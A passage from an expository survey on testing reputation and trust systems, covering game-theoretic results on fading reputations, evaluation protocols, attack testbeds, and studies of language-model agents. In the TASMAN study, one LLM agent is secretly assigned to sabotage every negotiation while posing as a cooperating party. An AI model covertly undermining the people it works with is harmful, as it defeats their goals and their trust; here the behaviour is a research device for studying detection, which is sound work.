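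The search left out very patient targets, so it did not find the reversal of the linear Beta result just past 0.9 in the earlier example. The result that all types end equal therefore holds only for impatient and moderately patient targets. The network results, including Certainty's lower scores, apply to targets that are even less patient.

The payoff curve matters as much as the update rule. Changing only the curve turns Beta from a model that cannot separate targets into one that can, and turns Sporas from monotonic to nonmonotonic. The Discount Factor model also has its own all-or-nothing payoff, so the test compares pairs of update rule and payoff. That payoff alone cannot explain the model's success, because the coasting target in the earlier example, which never reached a fixpoint, came from a moving average with an all-or-nothing payoff. To find out how much each part contributes,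 an evaluator would have to run every update rule with the same payoff.

### Limits that Hazard and Singh acknowledge

Hazard and Singh do not present the table as a ranking for all purposes. They expect trade-offs, where one system may converge better while another is more accurate, and they note that good convergence can mislead if the curve changes sharply near the fixpoint. They also warn that a system can fail the convergence test and still be effective. In some situations the target does best by choosing at random between good and bad behaviour, so a score that follows each choice will keep changing.

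Hazard and Singh call the amount of computation the method needs its biggest weakness. They suggest that approximate methods might give useful results with less computation, but they did not develop any.

A conclusive test of a system for human users would need a large controlled experiment, with enough data to show that the scores settle despite the noise. The 2013 version suggests prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses, as a possible psychological model of human raters. The 2009 report suggests testing with a malicious target that benefits from other agents' losses, since an angry customer or an extortionist may accept a loss to do harm.

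The paper's main practical advice is to run the test in a setting as close as possible to the real one, and over a range of settings if conditions change quickly. A system can do well when quality is fixed and badly when targets choose how to behave, and changing only who deals with whom can drastically change its results. This advice is hard to follow with the paper's own method, which can search only games little larger than the favour game.

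## When learning the truth weakens the incentive to behave well

A system does well on the strategic test if it learns a target's type quickly. But a firm may work hard mainly because customers are unsure of its type. To pass for an unusually conscientious firm, it has to behave like one, and it has less reason to do so once customers know its type. A system that learns a firm's type quickly could therefore leave customers worse off than one that never learns it.

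### A restaurant with something to prove

Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, explains the problem with a firm that chooses between high and low effort while each customer chooses between an expensive and a cheap product. The firm could be a restaurant, with these payoffs for each meal:

| | Customer orders the expensive meal | Customer orders the cheap meal |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | restaurant 2, customer 3 | restaurant 0, customer 2 |
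| Low effort | restaurant 3, customer 0 | restaurant 1, customer 1 |

Low effort always earns the restaurant 1 more on the current meal. Customers prefer the expensive meal only if they think high effort is at least 50% likely. If there is just one meal, the restaurant chooses low effort, the customer orders the cheap meal and each gets a payoff of 1, although both would prefer high effort and the expensive meal.

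Now suppose the restaurant stays open for years and serves a new customer each time. Customers can't see effort, but they know whether earlier meals were good. High effort produces a good meal 90% of the time and low effort 30% of the time. Customers also think there is a small chance that the owner is *committed*, meaning they always work hard whatever the profit. An ordinary owner can try to make customers believe they are committed.

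Fudenberg and Levine had shown that, because of this small doubt, an ordinary owner who is patient enough earns nearly 2 per meal on average in every equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither side would gain by changing alone). If customers knew that the owner was ordinary, the owner could earn at most 2 − (1 − 0.9)/(0.9 − 0.3), or about 1.83, and might earn only 1.

### Why the false reputation disappears

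Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that an ordinary owner can't keep this reputation forever.

Customers can't be right to expect an ordinary owner to work hard every time. If they did, they would learn nothing about the owner from a bad meal, since they would expect both kinds of owner to serve one bad meal in ten. They would not react to it, so an ordinary owner could gain 1 by slacking and lose nothing.

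Little changes if customers expect a few lapses. Suppose they think the owner is equally likely to be committed or ordinary, and expect an ordinary owner to work hard 98% of the time. A bad meal lowers their belief that the owner is committed from 50% to 47%, and a good one raises it to 50.3%. A lapse makes a bad meal more likely but not certain, so on average it lowers that belief by about two percentage points. The next customer still orders the expensive meal. Under Bayes' rule beliefs must eventually settle, so each meal tends to move them less, until an ordinary owner gains more from a lapse than they lose.

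The lapses add up, however. An owner who slacks one time in ten serves 84% good meals instead of 90%. If customers know that ordinary owners slack at this rate, about 530 meals are typically enough to turn odds of 99 to 1 that the owner is committed into odds of 99 to 1 against. With one lapse in fifty, it takes about 12,000 meals. (In the full model the rate of lapses changes with customers' beliefs.)

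If the owner is ordinary, the customers' belief that the owner is committed falls to zero with probability 1. Customers could stay unsure forever only if they came to expect the same behaviour from both kinds of owner, because otherwise the meals would keep giving them evidence. But then they would order the expensive meal however good or bad recent meals were, and an ordinary owner would start slacking, contrary to what customers expect.

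This fits with Fudenberg and Levine's result because their guarantee requires more patience as customers' doubt shrinks. An owner with a discount factor of 0.95 may be patient enough at the start but not after a few thousand meals.

Cripps and colleagues show that behaviour approaches an equilibrium of the game in which customers know the owner is ordinary. In some of those equilibria, the threat of losing customers still produces a good deal of effort. They also show that, under an extra technical condition, there is an equilibrium in which the restaurant almost certainly ends up making low effort at every meal. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) add in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that with some patterns of noise in the results, permanent low effort is the only equilibrium left.

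### The same weakness in a simple score

The theorem applies to customers who use Bayes' rule and correctly anticipate what an ordinary owner would do. Most reputation systems apply a formula instead, but if the formula's estimates become more certain over time, each lapse also changes the score less.

In the favour game with the Beta rule and a linear payoff, a target with a discount factor of 0.95 is less willing to do favours when its record is longer. If we hold the length of the record fixed, as Hazard and Singh did, the target does a favour only if it is worth at least 1.6 times its cost when the record has ten outcomes, 6 times with 100 and 51 times with 1,000. Under a moving average that puts a weight of 0.9 on the past, the threshold stays at about 1.5 however long the record is. A forgetting factor makes the score noisier but keeps the target's next action important.

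### When a reputation can last

The proof needs four conditions, and each of them can fail in a real market.

- *Results are noisy.* Any result must be possible after any level of effort. If customers could see effort directly, an ordinary owner with a discount factor of at least 0.5 could work hard forever, because a single lapse would expose them. Customers would never learn which kind of owner they had. Seeing effort doesn't help if committed owners also slack at random now and then, since one lapse then proves nothing.
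- *Effort shows up in the long-run results.* If high and low effort produced good meals equally often, customers could never tell the owners apart.
- *The committed behaviour is not already an equilibrium.* An owner can keep a reputation for low effort forever. Customers must also have a single best response to the committed behaviour. If the committed owner worked hard exactly half the time, customers wouldn't care which meal they ordered, and an ordinary owner with a discount factor above about 0.83 could behave the same way indefinitely.
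- *The owner's type never changes.* This is the easiest condition to doubt, since restaurants change hands and programs get new versions.

### Hiding the score does not help

In the restaurant example, the owner can work out what customers believe because everyone sees the same record. But many raters keep private records. A rater's opinion may then depend on the rater's own past actions, which the target can't observe, so the target doesn't know when a lapse would do little damage to its reputation.

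*Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows that the reputation disappears anyway. The main step is that the target can learn what the rater believes from how the rater treats it. If the rater keeps acting as if convinced that the target is committed, the target eventually becomes convinced that the rater believes this, and can then safely lapse. This requires the public results to carry some information about both the rater's actions and the target's.

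The result also covers raters who plan ahead, such as a company that uses the same supplier for years. For any small threshold, it guarantees a date, the same for every equilibrium, after which the rater's belief in the false reputation almost certainly stays below that threshold. The date depends on the details of the game and may be very late.

### Owners who can change

Cripps and colleagues concluded from their first result that a model of lasting reputation must keep renewing customers' uncertainty. The most natural way to do this is to let types change unobserved. Mailath and Samuelson describe a diner who has an unusually bad meal at a favourite restaurant. The diner will put the meal down to bad luck if the restaurant can't change, but may suspect a change if it can. The owner of a restaurant that can change therefore has to keep proving that it hasn't.

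They work through a version of a model by Phelan in which customers see the owner's effort. Suppose that after each period there is a 10% chance that a new owner takes over without anyone noticing, and that half of new owners are committed. If the owner is patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which beliefs and effort move like this:

| Periods of high effort since the last lapse | Customers' belief that the owner is committed | Chance that an ordinary owner works hard |
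|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 47% |
| 1 | 14% | 42% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | 59% | 0% |

An ordinary owner who reaches the bottom row always slacks, which sends the belief back to 5%, and the cycle starts again. The incentive to work hard lasts as long as the restaurant stays open, but an ordinary owner who was never replaced would work hard in about 42% of periods and slack in the rest.

Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, give a more general result for a long-run player who can be replaced at random without customers noticing. They derive a minimum for the player's average payoff, both at the start and after any history, so the guarantee no longer weakens as the record grows. Both minimums approach the *Stackelberg payoff*, the most the player could earn by publicly committing in advance to a way of behaving. This requires that customers consider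 a wide enough range of types possible, and that the player become very patient and replacement very rare at suitable relative speeds. The conditions on speed hold when the two sides deal with each other very often.

This guarantee is about what the owner earns, and it can be bad for customers. An owner who could commit to always working hard would earn 2 per meal, but committing to work hard just over half the time would earn nearly 2.5, because customers would still slightly prefer the expensive meal. Customers would then get about 1.5 per meal instead of 3.

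### Telling customers less

Another way to keep customers uncertain is to limit what they see. In a model by Ekmekci that Mailath and Samuelson describe, a ratings agency sees all the results but publishes only one of a few possible ratings. Customers see only the latest rating, so they never get enough information to identify the owner's type. In one equilibrium, a patient owner works hard except during rare punishment periods, when a low rating leads customers to buy the cheap product. The reputation effect is permanent, even though the owner's type never changes.

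Short records can have a similar effect, with more cheating. In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, customers see only a firm's last few actions. An ordinary firm behaves well until its visible record is clean, cheats, and then starts rebuilding.

Extra information can weaken the guarantee. Mailath and Samuelson present a result by Hu in which customers see effort and also get an independent signal about the owner's type each period, like an inspection that is sometimes wrong. If the inspection is wrong nearly half the time, a patient owner is still sure of earning almost 2 per meal. If it is wrong less than about 22% of the time, the guarantee falls below what the owner could earn with no reputation at all. Incentives might survive for other reasons, but this argument no longer ensures that they do.

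### Should scores tell agents apart?

Hazard and Singh say that a system may give every target a good score because it gets them all to behave well, whatever their type, and that this can be desirable. Yet they also call a system that doesn't discriminate between types "generally undesirable".

Both remarks can be right, because opposite behaviour can produce identical scores. No target did any favours in the linear Beta test, whereas every target would in a perfectly disciplined market. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart by monotonicity and has to look at what the targets did.

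The value of telling agents apart also depends on whether customers can act on the information. Suppose one system gets every agent to finish 80% of its tasks. Under another, patient agents finish 90% and impatient ones 20%, and the scores accurately identify each type. The second system gets more tasks done only if the patient agents can take on more than about 86% of the work. If they can take only half, customers get 55% of their tasks done, even though the scores are perfectly accurate.

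Some reputation systems that measure agents inaccurately may still encourage them to behave well. Hazard and Singh suggest that even a system that exaggerates first impressions, like the manager in their example, may be useful if everyone starts with the same score or if better scores bring greater rewards.

### Measuring behaviour as well as scores

An evaluator should therefore report how often targets behave well over time, alongside how accurate their scores are. This is easy in a simulation because the program can record the effort behind every result. The useful figures are the share of high effort in successive blocks of rounds, separately for each type, and customers' average gain. A system whose scores are within 0.02 of the truth while effort falls from 90% to 40% may serve customers worse than one whose scores are off by 0.10 while effort stays at 80%.

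The simulation has to run long enough for a reputation to wear out. An owner who slacks on one meal in fifty would still look committed after 1,000 meals. The simulation also needs noisy results, which the favour game doesn't have. It is worth running twice, once with fixed types and once with occasional unannounced replacements. If effort lasts only in the second case, the system depends on turnover among the agents.

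On a live platform, the evaluator usually can't see effort but can compare the same agents' results on similar jobs early and late in their careers, using checks that don't feed into the score. If an agent's results get worse while its score hardly moves, its long record may be keeping the score from falling.

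## Running a comparison between competing systems

Each test so far covers one danger, such as noise, missing work, false reports or a target that plans ahead. Someone choosing between two reputation systems has to put both through all of these tests under the same conditions, so the protocol below varies only the reputation system.

| Step | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Fix the market, the payoffs and the mix of agents before running anything | Crediting a system for an easy market or a generous payoff rule |
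| Give every system the same outcomes | Mistaking good luck for accuracy |
| Start agents at low, neutral and high scores | Crediting a system for a ranking that the evaluator supplied |
| Change some agents' reliability midway | Choosing a system that is accurate only while nothing changes |
| Add an agent that plays its best response | Calling a system secure because it survived a fixed list of attacks |
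| Repeat with many random seeds | Treating a lucky run as typical |

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, so the same seed always reproduces the same run.

### Carrying out the steps

The payoff curve, which turns scores into rewards, can matter as much as the update rule. If a system comes with its own payoff curve, the evaluator should run it twice, once with that curve and once with the curve the other systems use.

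Competing systems should be tested on the same outcomes. Suppose an evaluator tests two moving averages on the 80% agent, with weights of 0.9 and 0.85 on the past. Both scores average 0.80 in the long run. If each rule gets its own series of successes and failures, the gap between the scores at any moment has a standard deviation of 0.15 from chance alone. If both get the same series, the standard deviation is 0.03, and the evaluator needs about 1/22 as many runs to measure the gap with the same precision.

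When scores decide who gets the work, two systems will assign jobs to different agents, so their outcomes can't be identical. But the evaluator can decide in advance whether each agent would succeed at each job. Then, if both systems give job 57 to the same agent, they get the same result.

A comparison needs several starting scores because a single one can miss a trap. In the earlier example where raters returned favours only at scores of 0.5 or more, an impatient target's score rose from 0.40 but fell to zero from 0.30. A test that started everyone at 0.5 would miss the fall to zero.

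The midway change in agent quality should come after the scores have settled, and the run should continue long enough to measure recovery. Some agents should improve and others decline, because a badly rated agent that improves may not get any work that would show it.

The comparison should test the strategic agent at several levels of patience. In the linear Beta example, cooperation began only at a discount factor just above 0.9, so a test at 0.8 alone would suggest that the agent never cooperates. The comparison should also include known attacks that use many identities.

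The number of runs needed depends on the claim. Suppose a system passes if its score is in the right range in at least 95% of runs. A system whose true rate is only 90% would pass a test of 30 runs about 18% of the time, but a test of 300 runs less than 1% of the time.

For each system and condition, the evaluator should report the bias and variance of the scores, the time to tolerance, the recovery time and the results on Hazard and Singh's four criteria. The evaluator should also report how well customers did, how much the strategic agent earned and how many customers it cheated, and should list the worst runs separately because an average can hide them.

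### Plain average or moving average?

The table compares a plain average with a moving average that puts a weight of 0.9 on the past. Most of the figures come from the earlier calculations. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square distance from the agent's current reliability.

| Test | Plain average | Moving average | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability stays at 0.8: typical error after 200 tasks | 0.03 | 0.09 | plain |
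| Reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 after 200 tasks: further tasks until the average score is within 0.05 | 2,200 | 24 | moving |
| Reliability switches between 0.9 and 0.3 every 200 tasks: typical error | 0.30 | 0.13 | moving |
| Reliability switches between 0.85 and 0.75 every 200 tasks: typical error | 0.05 | 0.09 | plain |
| Target with a discount factor of 0.95 and a record of 1,000 tasks: how many times its cost a favour must be worth | 51 | 1.5 | moving |

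(The 51 is for the Beta rule, which is almost the same as a plain average at that length.)

The plain average performs better than the moving average when agents are stable or change only slightly, but worse when they change a lot or choose how to behave. Choosing the better rule therefore requires knowing which kind of agent the market has.

The winner can also depend on when the test stops. After the fall from 0.9 to 0.3, the moving average has the smaller typical error for about 950 tasks. At 200 tasks its error is 0.11 and the plain average's is 0.30, but at 2,000 tasks the moving average's error is still 0.11 and the plain average's has dropped to 0.06. The length of the run should therefore match the typical time between changes in real agents.

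A longer memory is a possible compromise, like the forgetting factor of 0.98 that let the Beta rule pass both parts of the earlier test.

### What earlier tools measured

Designers of file-sharing networks often reported how fast scores converged and how well the network kept out bad files. Kamvar and colleagues reported both for EigenTrust, but neither measure compares a peer's score with how often that peer sends good files. They also chose the attackers' behaviour themselves. Other common measures are the average error of the score, the number of unfair ratings a system catches, and the number of fair ratings it wrongly flags.

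Researchers from several countries built a shared test called the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed. Its agents are art appraisers who must judge works they may know little about and can ask one another for opinions. Irissappane, Jiang and Zhang list several problems with ART in *Towards a Comprehensive Testbed to Evaluate the Robustness of Reputation Systems*. Researchers found it hard to connect their own systems to ART, and ART couldn't run systems with a central service, such as eBay's. The most damaging problem was that the winning strategy ignored other appraisers' ratings, so ART's results are little help in deciding which reputation system is best.

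Choo, Jiang and Yu add in *COMPARS* that ART allowed only a few participants, kept attackers' behaviour fixed, and let nobody join or leave during a run. Kerr and Cohen's later testbed, TREET, simulated a more general marketplace and allowed sellers to collude, but Choo and colleagues object that it covered only marketplaces and particular attacks on them.

Kerr and Cohen's attacks are still a good starting list for an evaluator. But each is a fixed plan that may exploit one system's weakness and miss another's, so the attacks cannot show which system is hardest to cheat.

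#### The winner depends on the attack

Irissappane and colleagues tested five systems against six kinds of dishonest rater. An honest seller and a dishonest one competed for customers, and the dishonest seller's allies rated falsely. The robustness score is about 1 if all honest buyers choose the honest seller and about −1 if they all choose the dishonest one. The table shows average scores over 50 runs for four of the six kinds of rater.

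| System | Allies always lie | Allies open new accounts to escape bad reputations | Allies always lie and outnumber honest raters | Allies outnumber honest raters and open new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta with a filter for outlying raters | 0.87 | −0.18 | −0.99 | −0.30 |
| iCLUB | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Travos | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.16 | −0.98 |
| Weighted majority | 0.89 | −0.95 | 0.82 | −0.98 |
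| Personalized | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 | −1.00 |

The Personalized system, which judges raters by the buyer's own experience when there is enough of it, came first or joint first against four of the six attacks but failed completely against one of the others. The iCLUB system, which groups similar ratings together, came first less often but never had a negative average. A designer would choose iCLUB to guard against the worst case, or Personalized if they expected ordinary liars. Testing only the first attack would show almost no difference between the two systems.

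The averages also hide bad runs. When lying raters were in the majority, the Personalized system's score averaged 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.45. Since the best possible score is about 1, some runs must have scored near zero or below.

#### An attacker that plans ahead

COMPARS, which Choo and colleagues published in 2014, replaces the list of attacks with an attacker that plans its moves. Whenever a buyer approaches the attacker, the program simulates 15 versions of what the other users might do first and picks a typical one. From there it simulates two futures, one in which the attacker cheats and one in which it delivers. It repeats this for a few transactions ahead, and the attacker makes the first move of the most profitable path. COMPARS scores each system by the number of transactions the attacker needs to reach a profit goal, so a higher number means a safer system. Each system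 therefore faces the most effective attack that the attacker can find by planning a few transactions ahead.

Choo and colleagues compared EigenTrust with PeerTrust, another system for file-sharing networks, and TNA-SL, which gives more weight to direct experience. In their experiments, 100 users traded on a site like eBay. Cheating always paid twice as much as delivering, and a better score raised both payoffs. EigenTrust was by far the safest when the attacker planned one step ahead, but EigenTrust and TNA-SL were about equally safe when it planned five steps ahead. Under EigenTrust, the attacker does best by always delivering to the pre-trusted peers, whose opinions count most, and deciding case by case whether to cheat everyone else.

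PeerTrust gave every user a starting score of 1, the maximum, so an attacker could cheat from their first sale and keep a good score for a while. A test that gave new sellers a lower starting score would have missed this weakness.

Choo and colleagues warn that other payoffs or goals could change the ranking. Their measure also doesn't show how much harm the attacker does. With a profit goal of 60, a top-rated seller needs six honest sales at 10 each, and a seller just above the average score needs six cheats at 10 each. Both count as six transactions, so reporting the number of cheated customers would help distinguish the two. The experiments also have only one attacker with one account, and buyers leave feedback right after each sale, so they don't test an attacker who takes fifty orders at once and cheats every buyer before the first complaint appears.

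### When good scores don't lead to good decisions

All of these tools treat the reputation system and the way people use it as one thing. Sarker and colleagues separated them in TASMAN, a series of negotiations between language-model agents. In each game, five parties negotiate over a project, such as permits for freight hubs on Chicago's streets. They must settle five issues with four options each, which gives 1,024 possible deals. Each party privately scores the options, up to 100 points in total, and the honest parties should reject any deal worth less to them than a private minimum. The parties take turns proposing a deal, and the others vote. A deal passes if at least four parties support it, including the proposer. If no deal passes within 15 rounds, the game ends without one.

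One party, an aviation safety board, secretly wants every negotiation to fail. It can't block a deal alone, and in every game at least seven deals would satisfy all four honest parties. The same parties play 20 games, but each agent carries only its trust scores for the others from one game to the next. Sarker and colleagues ran every condition ten times with matched random seeds.

The agents formed trust in three ways. The Beta method described earlier used a forgetting factor of 0.9. In the rubric method, the model rated each party on five measures, such as how often the party voted no when one more yes vote would have saved the deal. In the free-form method, the model used its own criteria.

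Sarker and colleagues tested six models: Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 Mini, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and GPT already reached agreement in about 95% of games without trust scores, so the scores had little room to help. The models without reasoning often accepted deals below their own minimum. The researchers therefore focused on the reasoning versions of Gemini and Grok.

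#### Finding the saboteur

An agent counts as having identified the saboteur if it gives that party a strictly lower score than everyone else. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. In the main setting, with two honest parties who bargain hard and two who compromise easily, agents identified the saboteur in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game, depending on the model and method.

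The best method depended on the model. Averaged over all 20 games, Gemini did best with free-form trust (about 98%) and worst with the rubric (74% to 77%), while Grok did best with the rubric (95% to 97%) and worst with free-form trust (75% to 89%). The Beta method came second for both models, at 89% to 95%.

These figures measure ranking, and the scores themselves were less convincing. Under the Beta method, honest parties scored 0.75 to 0.80 and the saboteur scored 0.42 to 0.51, about what a stranger would score. The agents recorded plenty of good acts by the honest parties but few bad ones by the saboteur. A rule excluding anyone who scored below 0.4 would not have excluded the saboteur.

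Raters also read the same behaviour differently. With free-form trust and Grok, the hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56 and the easier-going parties gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often took its steady refusals as a sign of reliability.

#### Using the scores

The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal. "Guidance" means the agents were also told what the scores meant and how to use them when proposing and voting. In two control conditions, agents got the guidance with scores that contained no information about the other agents.

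| Condition | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one hard bargainer | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 41.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 36.5 |
| Every score fixed at 0.5, guidance | 36.5 | 49.0 | 41.5 | 31.0 |
| Random scores, guidance | 46.5 | 55.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |
| Beta, no guidance | 45.5 | 35.5 | 53.0 | 45.0 |
| Beta, guidance | 50.5 | 68.5 | 50.5 | 46.0 |
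| Rubric, no guidance | 41.0 | 37.0 | 48.5 | 43.0 |
| Rubric, guidance | 52.0 | 58.0 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Free-form, no guidance | 46.5 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| Free-form, guidance | 53.5 | 68.5 | 47.0 | 52.5 |

Trust raised agreement most for guided Grok agents in the setting with one hard bargainer, by 23 points, from 45.5% to 68.5%. Without guidance, no trust method raised agreement by a statistically significant amount compared with having no scores. So an accurate score may not improve outcomes, because the agents also have to act on it.

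Part of the 23-point gain may come from the guidance itself, since Grok agents with random scores gained 10 points, although that gain was not statistically significant. Real free-form scores added another 13 points, a statistically significant increase.

Sarker and colleagues call the lost value the *trust–agreement gap*, the difference between the agreement rate a model could reach with its scores under the best possible instructions and the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can try every instruction, but the improvement from any better instruction is a minimum for the gap. To measure such a minimum, they gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided Grok agents had formed. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 30.5 points for the Beta scores, 28 for the rubric scores and 16.5 for the free-form scores. Forming new scores under guidance added no clear further gain.

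The evidence for the gap comes from one model in one setting. With two hard bargainers, the same test gave gains of 3.5 to 8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Guidance made little difference to Gemini in either setting.

The negotiation records show that many failed games included a proposal every honest party could have accepted, and that one hard bargainer held out for more and voted no with the saboteur. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it realised in only 0.8% of these cases that this made its own vote decisive. Guided Grok agents reasoned more often that the saboteur would keep blocking, and settled. Gemini ignored or overrode its trust scores in 74% to 94% of such votes, which is consistent with its small gains.

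For guided Grok agents with free-form trust, lowering the starting score from 0.9 to 0.1 raised the rate of identifying the saboteur by 14 points, while agreement on deals stayed about the same. Sarker and colleagues also replayed the recorded evidence through the Beta rule with different forgetting factors. The rule identified the saboteur in 91.0% of assessments with a factor of 0.9 and in 89.8% with no forgetting. The saboteur had the same goal in all 20 games, so the study couldn't show whether forgetting helps detect a change. It also didn't test a saboteur that builds up trust before betraying it.

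### Swapping answers to test a memory

*Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) tests a reputation system by the decisions it leads to. A central language model chooses one of three other models' answers to each question. Gemma is the best of the three at maths, Phi at answering questions about documents and Qwen-Coder at code, though Qwen-Coder is not the best on every coding test. After each choice, the system learns which answers were correct and updates its memory.

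The memory is a moving average that also takes the subject into account. The system turns each question into a list of numbers and compares it with earlier questions. A peer's score for a new question is proportional to

the sum over past questions of γᵃ × (+1 if the peer was right, −1 if wrong) × similarity,

where a is the number of questions since then, γ is the forgetting factor and the similarity runs from 0 to 1. Success at algebra therefore raises a peer's score for geometry more than its score for history. The system can send the question straight to the peer with the highest score, or use the memory to adjust the central model's own judgement of each answer. It also tracks which peers tend to be right or wrong together.

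To test whether the memory detects a change, Feng and colleagues identified the most accurate peer on each of nine sets of questions. Where that peer was right and another was wrong, they swapped the two answers in 0%, 50%, 70% or 90% of cases, so a peer with a good record could suddenly look unreliable. The table shows the percentage of 2,685 questions for which the system chose a correct answer, with the smallest and the largest central models. The last two columns show simpler alternatives. One is a Beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9. The other always chooses the peer that was best overall in that version of the test, which nobody could know beforehand.

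| Answers swapped | Smallest model alone | Smallest with memory | Largest model alone | Largest with memory | Beta score | Best single peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.0 | 63.9 | 66.5 | 71.8 | 51.4 | 55.7 |
| 50% | 52.9 | 56.4 | 68.9 | 66.0 | 58.2 | 62.9 |
| 70% | 50.5 | 62.7 | 69.7 | 71.4 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| 90% | 46.2 | 71.1 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 75.2 | 75.8 |

The memory helped the smallest model most, raising its accuracy from 46.2% to 71.1% when 90% of answers were swapped. When 50% were swapped, it lowered the accuracy of four of the five central models by 1.9 to 3.9 points. Feng and colleagues explain that half of the record then supported each preference, so even an accurate memory gave no clear guidance. But Qwen-Coder was still right 62.9% of the time and the other two peers less than 45%, so a simple count over the whole test would have clearly favoured Qwen-Coder.

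The swapping also gave Qwen-Coder so many correct answers that choosing it every time beat four of the five central models with memory at both 70% and 90%. An evaluator should always include this kind of fixed choice as a baseline, because otherwise a large gain over a weak starting point can look like skill.

The Beta score did badly with no swaps, partly because it kept one score per peer for all subjects. Its short memory also let chance move each score by about 10 points, while the best peer's overall lead was only 7 to 9. A plain average would not have fixed this if it had also started with the record from the 2,963 training questions. Phi had the best record in training, and Gemma would have needed about 4,000 test questions to overtake it, more than the test contained.

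Feng and colleagues also tested 17,403 questions of other kinds without swapping. Sending each question to the peer with the best score got 60.7% right, against 59.1% for a majority vote. With the smallest central model, the vote did better on five of the six sets of questions. Using the scores did better overall because of the sixth, a set of hard reasoning problems on which Gemma was right 29% of the time and the other two peers less than 13%.
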